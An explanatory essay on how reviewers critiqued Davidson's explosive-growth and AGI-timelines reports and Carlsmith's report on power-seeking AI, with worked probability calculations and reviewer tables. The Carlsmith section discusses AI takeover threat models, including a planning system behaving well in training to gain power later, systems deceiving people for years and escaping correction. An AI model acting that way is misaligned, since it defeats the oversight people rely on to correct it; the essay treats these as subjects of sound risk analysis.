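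Davidson proposed that everyone might one day consume as much as Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Vollrath replied that the very rich buy things like hand-spun suits, whose appeal is that they take a lot of labour. In his example, 99 people each consume one unit of goods made with one unit of inputs, and Bezos consumes 10,000 units, each made with two units of inputs. If all 100 people consumed like Bezos, productivity (output per unit of input) would fall slightly, to one half. But Davidson was forecasting output, which rises about a hundredfold in this example, from 10,099 units to a million. Inputs also have to rise about a hundredfold, which is roughly what Davidson expected robots to make possible.

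By the end of the emails, Vollrath was sure that productivity would reach a maximum but open to the possibility that the maximum was 100 or 1,000 times today's level. His answer on the questionnaire is still 0%. It is hard to see how he could have defended a number that low by then, and Davidson doesn't seem to have asked him for a new one.

### Whose output, and for how long?

Korinek asked, "growth in what?" Gross domestic product counts what people consume and what they invest to consume later. It treats most of what an AI system uses, such as energy and server maintenance, as a cost of production. Korinek described two trading islands. The humans on one sell oil to the AIs on the other, whose technology improves very quickly, and get wonderful services in return. Those services are only a small part of what humans buy, and the price of energy keeps rising. The AIs' output almost doubles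 every year, while human output grows modestly. Human output could even fall if AIs bid up the price of things that humans need. Korinek considered this one of the central scenarios.

Korinek's objection is more awkward for Open Philanthropy than the others. Jones and Vollrath gave reasons to expect less growth, which might make AI look less urgent. Korinek argued that AI could transform the world without much growth in the official figures, so a low probability of explosive growth would not be very reassuring. Davidson mentioned the idea in a footnote and credited Korinek. He also told Jones that in future he wanted to separate human output from AI output, because AI output could plausibly grow at 30% a year for longer.

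Another published review, an email from an unnamed economist, was much more favorable. The reviewer found Davidson's assessment quite reasonable and saw no reason why AI-driven growth could not pass 30%, at least for a time, but questioned how long it could last. The reviewer assumed that no one could consume more than about $4 billion a year, which was roughly how much Bill Gates's wealth grew in one year. Average output per person would reach that level after 46 years at 30% growth, compared with at least 600 years at 2%. Beyond that point, people might want variety or happiness more than output.

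Davidson replied that better technology might keep growth going for longer, and the reviewer agreed. The reviewer also wondered whether humans would stay in charge of the AI systems producing that growth, a question that growth models don't normally include.

Jones, too, objected less to a short burst. A decade of 30% growth seemed more plausible to him than a century, which would make people 250 billion times richer, a figure he considered practically the same as infinity. Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. Davidson's definition of explosive growth requires only a little more than ten years, so the two were closer on this point than Jones's opening verdict of "very unlikely" suggests, although Jones never gave a probability.

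### What Davidson changed

Korinek's review led to the clearest revisions. A note at the top says that Davidson made substantial changes after the review, often because of it, and he marked three of them in the text:

- He now wrote about increasing returns to all inputs that people can accumulate, instead of only labour and capital.
- He made it clear that every growth model might leave out something important.
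- He explained more clearly the difference between models that explain the source of growth and those that take it as given.

The change to "accumulable inputs" appears throughout the published report. Open Philanthropy asked Korinek, who had read an early draft, whether Davidson was right to work towards publishing it, and Korinek thought he was.

Jones and Vollrath, the most sceptical economists, reviewed the report later. Davidson lists them among the four reviewers who read the final version, so they had the least opportunity to change it. The only recorded edit from either review was to the abstract. Vollrath thought that Davidson treated explosive growth as the default and expected readers to persuade him otherwise. Davidson said that he had meant to compare two possible defaults, steady growth since about 1870 and accelerating growth over 10,000 years, and suspected that the abstract's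 wording had given the wrong impression.

Vollrath suggested that the report open instead with the fact that income per person in rich countries has grown at about 2% a year for over a century. The published report's summary does begin that way, but without the earlier drafts nobody can tell whether Vollrath's suggestion was the reason.

Korinek and Vollrath also questioned Davidson's argument from knife-edge conditions. Korinek replied that any theory that makes predictions has to impose strict conditions, as Newton's physics does. Davidson kept a long appendix on the subject in the published report but said it was not a core part of the report's argument. He may have written that before he heard from them.

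### Later use of the reviews

Critics of explosive growth kept discussing Davidson's report for years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes the report and a newer paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu as useful thought experiments but limited in their methods.

The reviews came up again in 2025, during an online debate about GATE, a model of AI and economic growth from the research organisation Epoch AI. One commenter complained that a list of arguments against explosive growth had left out the best one, Baumol's cost disease, and quoted Vollrath and Jones at length, including the passage about the Illinois corn harvest. As the commenter understood GATE, it distinguishes between many tasks in production but has in effect only one product for people to consume, so spending can't shift towards products that improve more slowly. Vollrath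 had called it a "truly unbelievable assumption" that AI would improve every product at precisely the same rate, and the commenter thought GATE relied on this assumption.

The replies made many of the same points as Davidson's. One person argued that improvement need not be equal everywhere, only fast enough in the sectors that hold the others back. The same person said Baumol's argument would have persuaded people in a farming society that 3% growth was impossible, which is close to Davidson's imaginary debate in 1600. Others thought growth was the wrong thing to argue about, since AI might change the world enormously without raising measured output, much as Korinek had said.

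The commenter quoted only the sceptics' opening statements, so readers new to the reviews would not have learned from the debate that Vollrath had conceded several exceptions by email, or that Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible. Someone replied by asking sceptics to quantify how tight the bottleneck is. Jones and Davidson had begun to do this four years earlier, but nobody in the discussion took up their disagreement about $\rho$.

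## What did reviewers say about the semi-informative priors report?

Reviewers of Davidson's semi-informative priors report criticized it over what a probability can express when there is very little evidence behind it, while the economists who reviewed his work on growth mostly disagreed with him about how economies behave. The published reviews of the priors report are by Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell; Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University; and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who wrote one together.

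### How the forecast works

Davidson treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The chance of success is unknown but the same in every trial, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate of that chance. Similarly, someone fishing in an unfamiliar lake would lower their estimate of how many fish it holds after each hour without a bite.

The calculation starts from the first-trial probability $f$, which is the chance of success that a sensible person would have given the very first year. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next year succeeds is

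$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

This formula uses one "virtual success", the setting Davidson prefers. The general formula replaces $n$ with $n/v$, where $v$ is the number of virtual successes, so with ten virtual successes each failure counts a tenth as much.

Suppose that $f$ is 1/300. After 64 failed years, up to the end of 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. To get the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, work out the chance that all of the next 16 years fail and subtract it from 1. Almost everything in the product cancels:

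$$1 - \frac{363}{364} \times \frac{364}{365} \times \dots \times \frac{378}{379} = 1 - \frac{363}{379} = \frac{16}{379} \approx 4.2\%$$

If $f$ is 1/100 instead, the same steps give 16/179, or 8.9%. Both results match Davidson's published figures. The last column of the table shows what the forecast would be without updating on the 64 failures.

| First-trial probability $f$ | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2036, ignoring the failures |
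|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 20% | almost 100% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% | 28% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1/3000 | 1/3064 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession, a classic way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Davidson rejected it because it implies that in 1956 people should have been 91% sure of getting AGI within ten years. In the lower rows, the forecast stays close to the starting belief, because someone who expected a very hard problem isn't surprised by 64 years without a solution.

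### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Because nobody can measure $f$, Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, or groups of cases that resemble the development of AGI in some way. One consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. In Open Philanthropy's blog post accompanying the report, he used this class to argue for at least a 5% chance of success in the first 50 years, which makes $f$ about 1/950 or higher. The other classes are technologies that transformed work, technologies under development that might transform society, and famous mathematical conjectures.

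Davidson considered all these arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He favoured values from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. That range alone moves the forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, counts the choice of reference classes among the most important parts of the framework.

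Davidson's central estimate is about 8% and not 4% because he also counted trials by effort. In one version a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put in, and in another it is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. He expected both to grow quickly, which packs more trials into the years before 2036. The researcher version gives 8% and the computation version 15%. He gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30%, and gave the last 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. A plain average comes out very close to his answer:

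$$0.3 \times 4\% + 0.3 \times 8\% + 0.3 \times 15\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 8.1\%$$

Davidson's own calculation then shifts weight towards the versions that gave a higher probability to AGI not having been developed yet. If one version had given a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another 25%, equal starting weights would become two thirds and one third. Davidson set the starting weights by intuition. Statisticians call such weights a hyperprior, or a prior over priors.

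### Halpern on known chances and ignorance

Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive. If the goal was a single estimate, he thought Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other. But he wouldn't have bet money on it, and he thought a single estimate was the wrong goal. (Readers later disagreed about whether to call the three reviews negative.)

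Halpern gave the example of two coins, one that you know is fair and one that is biased, though you don't know which way or how much. You would probably give heads a probability of one half for both, although you know much more about the first. A single set of probabilities therefore doesn't show how much you know. A prior over priors could show this, since it keeps several forecasts with a weight on each, but Halpern objected that Davidson then averages them. Three equally weighted forecasts of 8% would have the same average as forecasts of 1%, 8% and 15%, so the reader would lose the information about confidence.

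The model keeps some of that information. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head would still be one half for the fair coin but 11/12 for the unknown one, if every bias was equally likely to begin with. Davidson's forecast likewise falls as failures accumulate because it starts from uncertainty about the true chance. The difference disappears when someone has to act now and looks only at the average probability.

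Halpern's main concern was that the report didn't explain how to use its forecasts to make decisions, which he thought was the point of forecasting. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest average payoff. Halpern preferred a rule he had developed with Samantha Leung, based on regret, meaning how much worse an action turns out than the best available one. For each action, you find the forecast under which you would expect the most regret, after allowing for the forecast's weight. You then choose the action for which this worst case is mildest.

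In his reply, Davidson accepted that averaging is appropriate only for someone who intends to maximise the average payoff. He had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and comparing decision rules would have meant specifying possible actions and their payoffs. He then tried Halpern's rule on an invented example:

| When AGI arrives | Payoff from investing in AI safety | Payoff from not investing |
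|---|---|---|
| Soon | 3 | 1 |
| Much later | 0 | 1 |

If four of five equally weighted forecasts put AGI far away and one puts it near, investing has an average payoff of 3/5, compared with 1 for not investing. The usual rule of choosing the higher average payoff therefore favors not investing. Halpern's rule compares the worst regret from each choice, which is 1 for investing, if AGI is far away, and 2 for not investing, if AGI is near. It therefore favors investing.

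Davidson's example depends on the equal weights. If the fifth forecast had less than half the weight of each of the others, its weighted regret would drop below 1 and investing would also be the wrong choice under Halpern's rule. Still, the reply makes the useful point that someone who rejects the precision of Davidson's forecast can have more reason to prepare for AGI.

Halpern also worried about changing circumstances. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, each one changes the chance of success afterwards. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. He guessed that ten smart people could think of more such factors, and wanted the model to allow for "unknown unknowns". Davidson agreed that he had probably missed some factors and that readers should treat the result as one perspective. He didn't discuss the changing chances in his reply,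 although the report does include models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence.

### Hájek, Strasser and Hanson

The draft that Hájek and Strasser read gave a final probability of 7.3%. They called it a nice summary but objected to the decimal place, because the question was vague, the inputs were imprecise and Davidson had made arbitrary choices. They thought a wider range was appropriate.

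They also raised the more radical possibility that no exact probability is justified. Davidson's range contains the exact probabilities he considers defensible, so a reader may still pick 3% or 12% and believe it. Some philosophers, including James Joyce of the University of Michigan, hold that evidence can be too thin to justify any exact number. On that view, the right attitude to AGI by 2036 is itself a range of probabilities, and believing exactly 8% is a mistake even if 8% is in the middle of the range.

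In the published report, Davidson describes his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief rather than objective chances, and attributes the wide range to "highly subjective judgments". This addresses the complaint about arbitrary inputs but not the philosophical objection, because he still combines everything into one exact distribution.

In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson complained that the report's key assumptions were scattered, so readers had to search for them. In an ideal mathematical paper, a reader who trusts the author to avoid errors can take the assumptions and conclusions from the opening pages and skip the rest.

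Hanson had a more serious objection to the shape of the forecast. In Davidson's basic model, AGI is most likely to arrive in the first year, and the probability falls each year after that. If AGI takes many steps, the true curve is closer to a hump, with almost no probability in the early decades. The two curves could have the same median but give very different probabilities for early dates. He was therefore more comfortable using such a simple model for medians than for low percentiles, but the report is mainly about the low percentiles.

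Davidson's defence is in an appendix, and the reviewed draft already included a version of it. He compared his model with ones in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models start with a much lower annual chance of success, but after a few decades they agree with his to within a factor of two, because it's possible that only one step remains. He expected other reasonable models to differ by less than a factor of two as well, but conceded that the argument wasn't conclusive and that he had spent little time working outside his own framework.

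This is a fair defence for someone who has no idea how many steps remain. Few people who followed AI in 2021 were in that position. One weakness Davidson listed was that his near-term predictions were too high, because he hadn't accounted for how far the best systems of the time were from AGI.

### What changed before publication

| | Reviewed draft | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate for 2036 | 7.3%, or "around 7%" in the questionnaire | about 8% |
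| Range | 1% to 17% | 1% to 18% |
| Forecasts averaged into one | yes | yes |
| Decision rules compared | no | no |
| Where the assumptions are | not fully known; one draft was in at least three files | main inputs in the summary, details in footnotes and appendices |

The decimal place was removed, as Hájek and Strasser would have wanted, but the range grew by only one percentage point. The rise from 7% to 8% is harder to explain. The published summary has the same 12 results for different inputs as the questionnaire's table, except that 1.5% has become 1%.

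Reviewers also had smaller effects on the report. One of the passages that Davidson clarified for Halpern assumed that the number of AI researchers would keep growing exponentially, which Halpern pointed out would eventually give the world more AI researchers than people. In one footnote, Davidson thanks Hájek and Strasser for a link with reference classes. In another, he lists further classes that reviewers had suggested, such as hard business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality or turning lead into gold cheaply, and says he isn't sure what values of $f$ these would give. The ancient ambitions could well have lowered $f$, which matters more than any other input, so working out these values might have been the most useful revision he could have made.

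Hanson's complaint is only partly out of date. Davidson had divided one draft into separate files, whereas the published summary explains the four main inputs and has a table of the values behind the low, central and high estimates. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the current copy of the blog post, also explains the method in two stages without formulas. But some important assumptions are still hard to find:

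- The questionnaire labelled the columns of its table with conservative, central or aggressive forecasts of research effort as well as low, central or high values of $f$. The published summary has nearly the same numbers but mentions only $f$, so a reader could easily think that $f$ explains the whole difference.
- The summary gives the computation version a weight of 30%. Only in the detailed inputs near the end does it become clear that 25 of those 30 points use first-trial probabilities based on Cotra's biological anchors. The two forecasts are less independent than they look.

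Epoch AI's guide, which Davidson commented on in detail, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His best guess is 1/300, and 4% is the forecast for 2036. In the current online version of Davidson's report, one worked example still has 1/100 where the formula gives 1/1000, though this doesn't affect the forecast.

### Does the imprecision matter?

How much the objection matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. Davidson chose 2036 partly to make his result easy to compare with Karnofsky's earlier estimate of more than 10%, and the objection is very damaging to that comparison. A range of 1% to 18% extends well to both sides of 10%, so the report can't settle whether Karnofsky's number was too high.

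Another of Davidson's conclusions holds up much better because it doesn't depend on an exact value of $f$. He argued that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it by 2036. In his framework, anyone whose forecast is well below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The table of first-trial probabilities supports his argument, since at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the forecast by only one percentage point.

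The dispute matters to a grantmaker only if a decision would change within the range. It would matter to one that needs a 5% chance of AGI by 2036 to fund AI safety, but not to one that needs only 1%. The imprecision had little effect on the explosive growth report, where this forecast supplied only about two of the 44 percentage points in Davidson's estimate for 2080, so even doubling it would not have changed the result much.

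Hanson's objection to the low percentiles is a bigger problem for the 8% estimate than the complaints about precision from Hájek, Strasser and Halpern, which were reasons not to rely too much on the exact figure. Hanson gave a reason to think that the model is least reliable at the dates Davidson used it for.

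## How far apart were reviewers' probabilities on power-seeking AI?

Reviewers of Carlsmith's power-seeking report gave a probability for each step of its argument. Twelve reviewers put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so the highest estimate was almost four million times the lowest.

### The six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems beat the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they base those plans on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. He worries that they would have a reason to seek power under a wide range of objectives, because power helps with most objectives,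 an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence.

The argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. Timelines, 65%: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith doesn't argue for this in the report. He relied on Open Philanthropy's other investigations, on experts and on his own forecast.
2. Incentives, 80%: people will have strong reasons to build APS systems. He expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but thought that collections of narrow systems might do the work instead.
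3. Alignment difficulty, 40%: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power against human wishes than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures, 65%: some APS systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
5. Disempowerment, 40%: this will go on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
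6. Catastrophe, 95%: that loss will be an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means that it drastically reduces how good the future can be. He admitted that he hadn't thought about this one very much.

Multiplying the six gives his headline figure:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%$$

Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, for example because somebody builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity. He didn't trust the total much, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from 1% to 40%. The form Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers gives the bottom of that range as 0.1%, so he must have raised it. He also warned that most of the people he talks to about AI risk, including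 his friends and colleagues, already worry about it.

### The twelve reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form reviewers filled in, asks for a "rough probability" for each premise and then an overall probability. It says that the claims are imprecise and that a loose sense of the reviewer's view is enough. Reviewers could email one of Carlsmith's colleagues anything they didn't want him to see.

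The reviewers read Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own, which may have influenced them. Four of the 11 who gave a probability for the incentives premise chose exactly his 80%, and Aschenbrenner matched him on three premises in a row. The table doesn't show whether they were influenced or simply agreed with him.

All figures below are percentages. The last column is each reviewer's total divided by their answer on timelines, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible by 2070. This column is not in the public table.

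| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total | Total if APS systems are feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for the last three together | – | – | over 77 | over 90 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 | 84 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 46 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 | 16 |
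| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 14 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 | 20 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
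| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 8 |

The median total is about 2.75%, roughly half of Carlsmith's estimate. The mean is about 17%, because two very high answers raise it. A grantmaker could reasonably use either figure, but the mean would justify considerably more concern.

The table has several defects:

- Soares answered a shorter version of the argument, so most of his numbers don't line up with anyone else's. Wallace gave no answer on catastrophe, and Anonymous 2 gave none on alignment difficulty.
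- Anonymous 2 may have misread the last premise. The answer implies that permanent disempowerment would almost certainly not be a catastrophe, which is a strange view, and the public table marks it as a possible misinterpretation. The same reviewer's answer on timelines could mean either 99% or 0.99%. Leaving this reviewer out raises the median to 3.5%.
- Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, not 65%. This need not be a mistake, since the table's heading allows for totals that reviewers reached in some other way, and Kokotajlo had objected to the multiplication.
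- The answers come from different years. Aschenbrenner described his as his views in about July 2021, while Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews came out later. Without those two the median is 2%.

### Which premises divided the reviewers

Reviewers' answers are best compared by ratio, because the total is the product of the premises' probabilities and halving any one of them halves the total. Thorstad and Anonymous 2 gave a few answers so low that they dominate the range, so the table shows the range with and without them. It includes Soares only under timelines.

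| Premise | All who answered | Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | Highest divided by lowest, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% to over 99% | 10% to 90% | 9 |
| Incentives | 20% to 90% | 50% to 90% | 1.8 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 80% | 15% to 80% | 5.3 |
| High-impact failures | 10% to 95% | 10% to 95% | 9.5 |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% or less to 95% | 20% to 95% | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | far below 0.1% to 98% | 50% to 98% | 2 |

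Thorstad's total is very low because he gave 0.1% on alignment difficulty and 0.5% on disempowerment. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would be 0.7%, a little above Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's.

Reviewers' total probabilities depended heavily on their timelines. Wallace's total was only 2%, mostly because he gave APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, his answers imply a risk of about 20%, more than twice Carlsmith's 8%. Across all twelve reviewers, the median risk if APS systems are feasible is about 10%, slightly higher than Carlsmith's. So the typical reviewer was less worried than Carlsmith about the period before 2070, but not about APS systems themselves. The report leaves timelines to Open Philanthropy's other investigations, and Nanda complained that it should have discussed them more.

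Reviewers' stated disagreements didn't always match their numbers. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) named correction and catastrophe as his two main disagreements. But his 25% on timelines, against Carlsmith's 65%, lowers the total more than his answer on either correction or catastrophe.

#### Alignment difficulty

Garfinkel considered this the most important disagreement. Suppose that developers train a personal assistant by rewarding behaviour they like. Training would turn it into a competent world conqueror only if people kept rewarding the many kinds of behaviour in between, such as clumsy attempts at violence and manipulation. Garfinkel pointed out that pouring gunpowder into the pockets would be a very easy way to make exploding trousers, but no sensible way of making trousers goes wrong like that. He thought it an open question whether an AI that kills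 everyone is more like exploding trousers or a plane crash.

Carlsmith liked the example, but told Garfinkel in his reply that he was less worried about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour with a bad cause. A system that plans might behave well during training to gain power later, and the rewards would reinforce its scheming. He conceded that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and that he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. Garfinkel agreed that planning probably makes AI more dangerous but was confused about how much.

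Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad later argued that the case for worrying about power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences of the idea supports one. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, had made a related point in 2023, arguing that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals but that he was unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might well fail.

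Carlsmith later accepted part of this. He said that whether an AI will seek power in the situations it actually meets depends on how well people can control its objectives, abilities and circumstances. He now described the report's section on this as more of a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument for expecting the problem. That is a significant concession about a premise on which reviewers disagreed so much. It still doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%, because a weak argument for a claim is a reason to be unsure about it, but isn't enough on its own to make someone nearly certain that it's false.

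#### Warning shots and correction

Aschenbrenner thought that people would probably be able to stop misaligned systems. He argued that competition already restrains powerful agents with bad objectives, such as China and Amazon, and that humans would also have other AI systems on their side. He thought computing hardware would be easy to cut off, because a navy could stop shipments of chips and missiles could destroy data centres. In his view, AIs could disempower humanity only if many different systems failed in the same way and deceived people for years.

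Carlsmith answered that no single AI has to take over. Humans constantly compete with one another and no one person rules the world, but chimpanzees still have very little say in what happens to them. AIs could similarly hold one another in check while leaving humans with little power. He also argued that different systems might fail together, because if nobody has worked out how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He considered defences that rely on narrower AI a "temporary fix", if they worked at all.

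In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares criticized the same part of the report from the opposite direction. He argued that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so humanity would get few warnings, and he expected it to waste any it got. He wrote that COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and that it hadn't led the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

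Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling, but noted how strongly countries had reacted to much smaller nuclear accidents. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could imagine countries banning research and threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change people's minds but thought such a disaster too unlikely, because the AI would have to be dangerous enough to kill 50 million people but too weak to kill everyone.

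The line between high-impact failures and disempowerment was also unclear. Garfinkel couldn't picture what $1 trillion of damage would consist of. It could be a financial crash, a pandemic or a bad economic policy, and some of these would be much stronger evidence of the danger of disempowerment than others. He would have preferred to skip the premise about high-impact failures. Anonymous 1 gave only 10% to high-impact failures but 90% to disempowerment if they occurred, while Garfinkel gave 50% and 30%. Multiplying each pair gives 9% and 15%, so the two reviewers disagreed much less about whether AI would reach disempowerment than about the stage at which people would stop it. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AIs could outgrow human institutions without damaging anything.

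#### Would losing power be a catastrophe?

Most reviewers thought that humans losing power to AIs would be an existential catastrophe, though their reasons and confidence differed. Aschenbrenner gave 50%, because AIs that escaped correction would probably be only subtly misaligned and might have better values than people. Garfinkel, at 75%, raised the possibility that humans would never give up power on purpose, even if they ought to. They might mistreat AIs or keep the number of AIs far below what would be morally best, in which case losing power by accident could be an improvement. Tarsney made a similar point. Carlsmith thought that sharing power with AIs may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

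### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was much higher, and he blamed part of the difference on the six-step format. He argued that people don't like to look overconfident, so they tend to give each step a moderate probability. If everyone gives each step about 50%, an argument with $n$ steps gets a total probability of about $1/2^n$ whatever its subject, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The report gives six steps in the main text and three in an appendix, and its 5% is close to the geometric mean of 1.6% and 12.5%, about 4.4%. Soares worried that Carlsmith's total mostly reflected the format.

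The appendix was probably a response to this criticism, which Soares and his colleagues had made of an earlier draft. In it, Carlsmith reduces the argument to timelines (65%), alignment difficulty (35%) and an existential catastrophe if both are true (20%), which again comes to about 5%. But he chose these numbers to agree with the longer version, and admitted that the exercise did little to remove bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

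Carlsmith also rewrote the argument in terms of survival, which came out at 95%. Soares wasn't satisfied with this either, because in this version humanity survives if any one of several things goes right, so moderate answers make survival look likely. He suggested a version in which three things all have to go right: people get at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. These weren't his real numbers, but the example shows that moderate-sounding answers can produce a very high risk as easily as a low one.

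The table shows how much the choice matters when someone gives every step the same probability.

| Probability given to each step | Catastrophe, if it needs three steps | Catastrophe, if it needs six steps | Catastrophe, if survival needs six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 98% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 88% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 74% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 47% |

Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts. For example, the chance that lightning will strike you while a shark eats you next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, is tiny, and anyone estimating it should multiply the probabilities of the parts. The skill is in splitting an argument where it naturally divides and making any hidden common cause a separate premise. He thought three steps were close to the minimum here: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a problem, and people have to fail to solve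 it. He also doubted that the six premises missed more than half of the risk.

He objected that humanity could survive without meeting all three conditions in Soares's argument. It has some chance of surviving even if AI arrives within 20 years, and a mediocre research community might still solve the problem if it is easy. This is a good reply to Soares's particular example, but Soares could still look for conditions that really are necessary.

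Carlsmith and Soares agreed on more than their estimates of 5% and 77% suggest. Soares pointed out that if the first few steps of a forecast come true, its author was probably right about something important, so the later steps should become more likely. Carlsmith accepted this and suggested what that something might be: very fast AI progress, civilisation's general incompetence, or the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI at Soares's institute, is generally right. But Carlsmith thought the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when APS systems arrive or how well people respond.

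Lifland compared the problem to strategy games, in which players often think about how to reach a winning position as well as how to avoid losing. For AI, a winning position would be one where no one is ever likely to release an AI that disempowers humanity. Many companies and governments may be able to build such an AI, and a single reckless actor could be enough. Someone who asks whether a particular AI will take over can easily overlook this, and so give much less than 90% to a premise that deserves 90% or more. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a winning position was necessary and that the report could have emphasised it, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, including human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one could still ask which states are stable enough to avoid the obvious catastrophes. His overall probability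 was 30%, or 35 to 40% if he included AI catastrophes outside the six premises.

Some evidence about the size of the bias comes from people who estimated the total in more than one way:

- Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him a little. He said he would have expected something closer to a couple of per cent, and he was open to the idea that having so many steps had pulled the number down.
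- Soares got 77% with three steps. When he quickly filled in all six (85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100%), he got 69%.
- Kokotajlo stated 65% where his answers give 44%.

All three differences go in the direction Soares predicted. Two of the three people already believed in the bias, so they weren't neutral, but Garfinkel was one of the least worried reviewers. His difference is also the largest, about a factor of five. Applied to Carlsmith's 5%, it would give about 25%, still far below Soares's answer. Most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares must come from their beliefs about AI. Carlsmith himself attributed the gap to being slightly more optimistic than Soares about many things, which added up.

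Critics have kept using the argument, sometimes carelessly. In one later discussion, a critic dismissed the 5% as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, saying the report gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another participant, who also thought the report suffered from the fallacy, pointed out that the 80% is for strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower category, and the critic accepted the correction. A third offered to bet that the incentives already existed, suggesting $1 billion of annual spending as the threshold. They couldn't agree on what to bet on, partly because the report doesn't define how strong the incentives have to be.

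### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also published a much larger set of answers. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment. Open Philanthropy doesn't normally publish such contracts, but it published this one.

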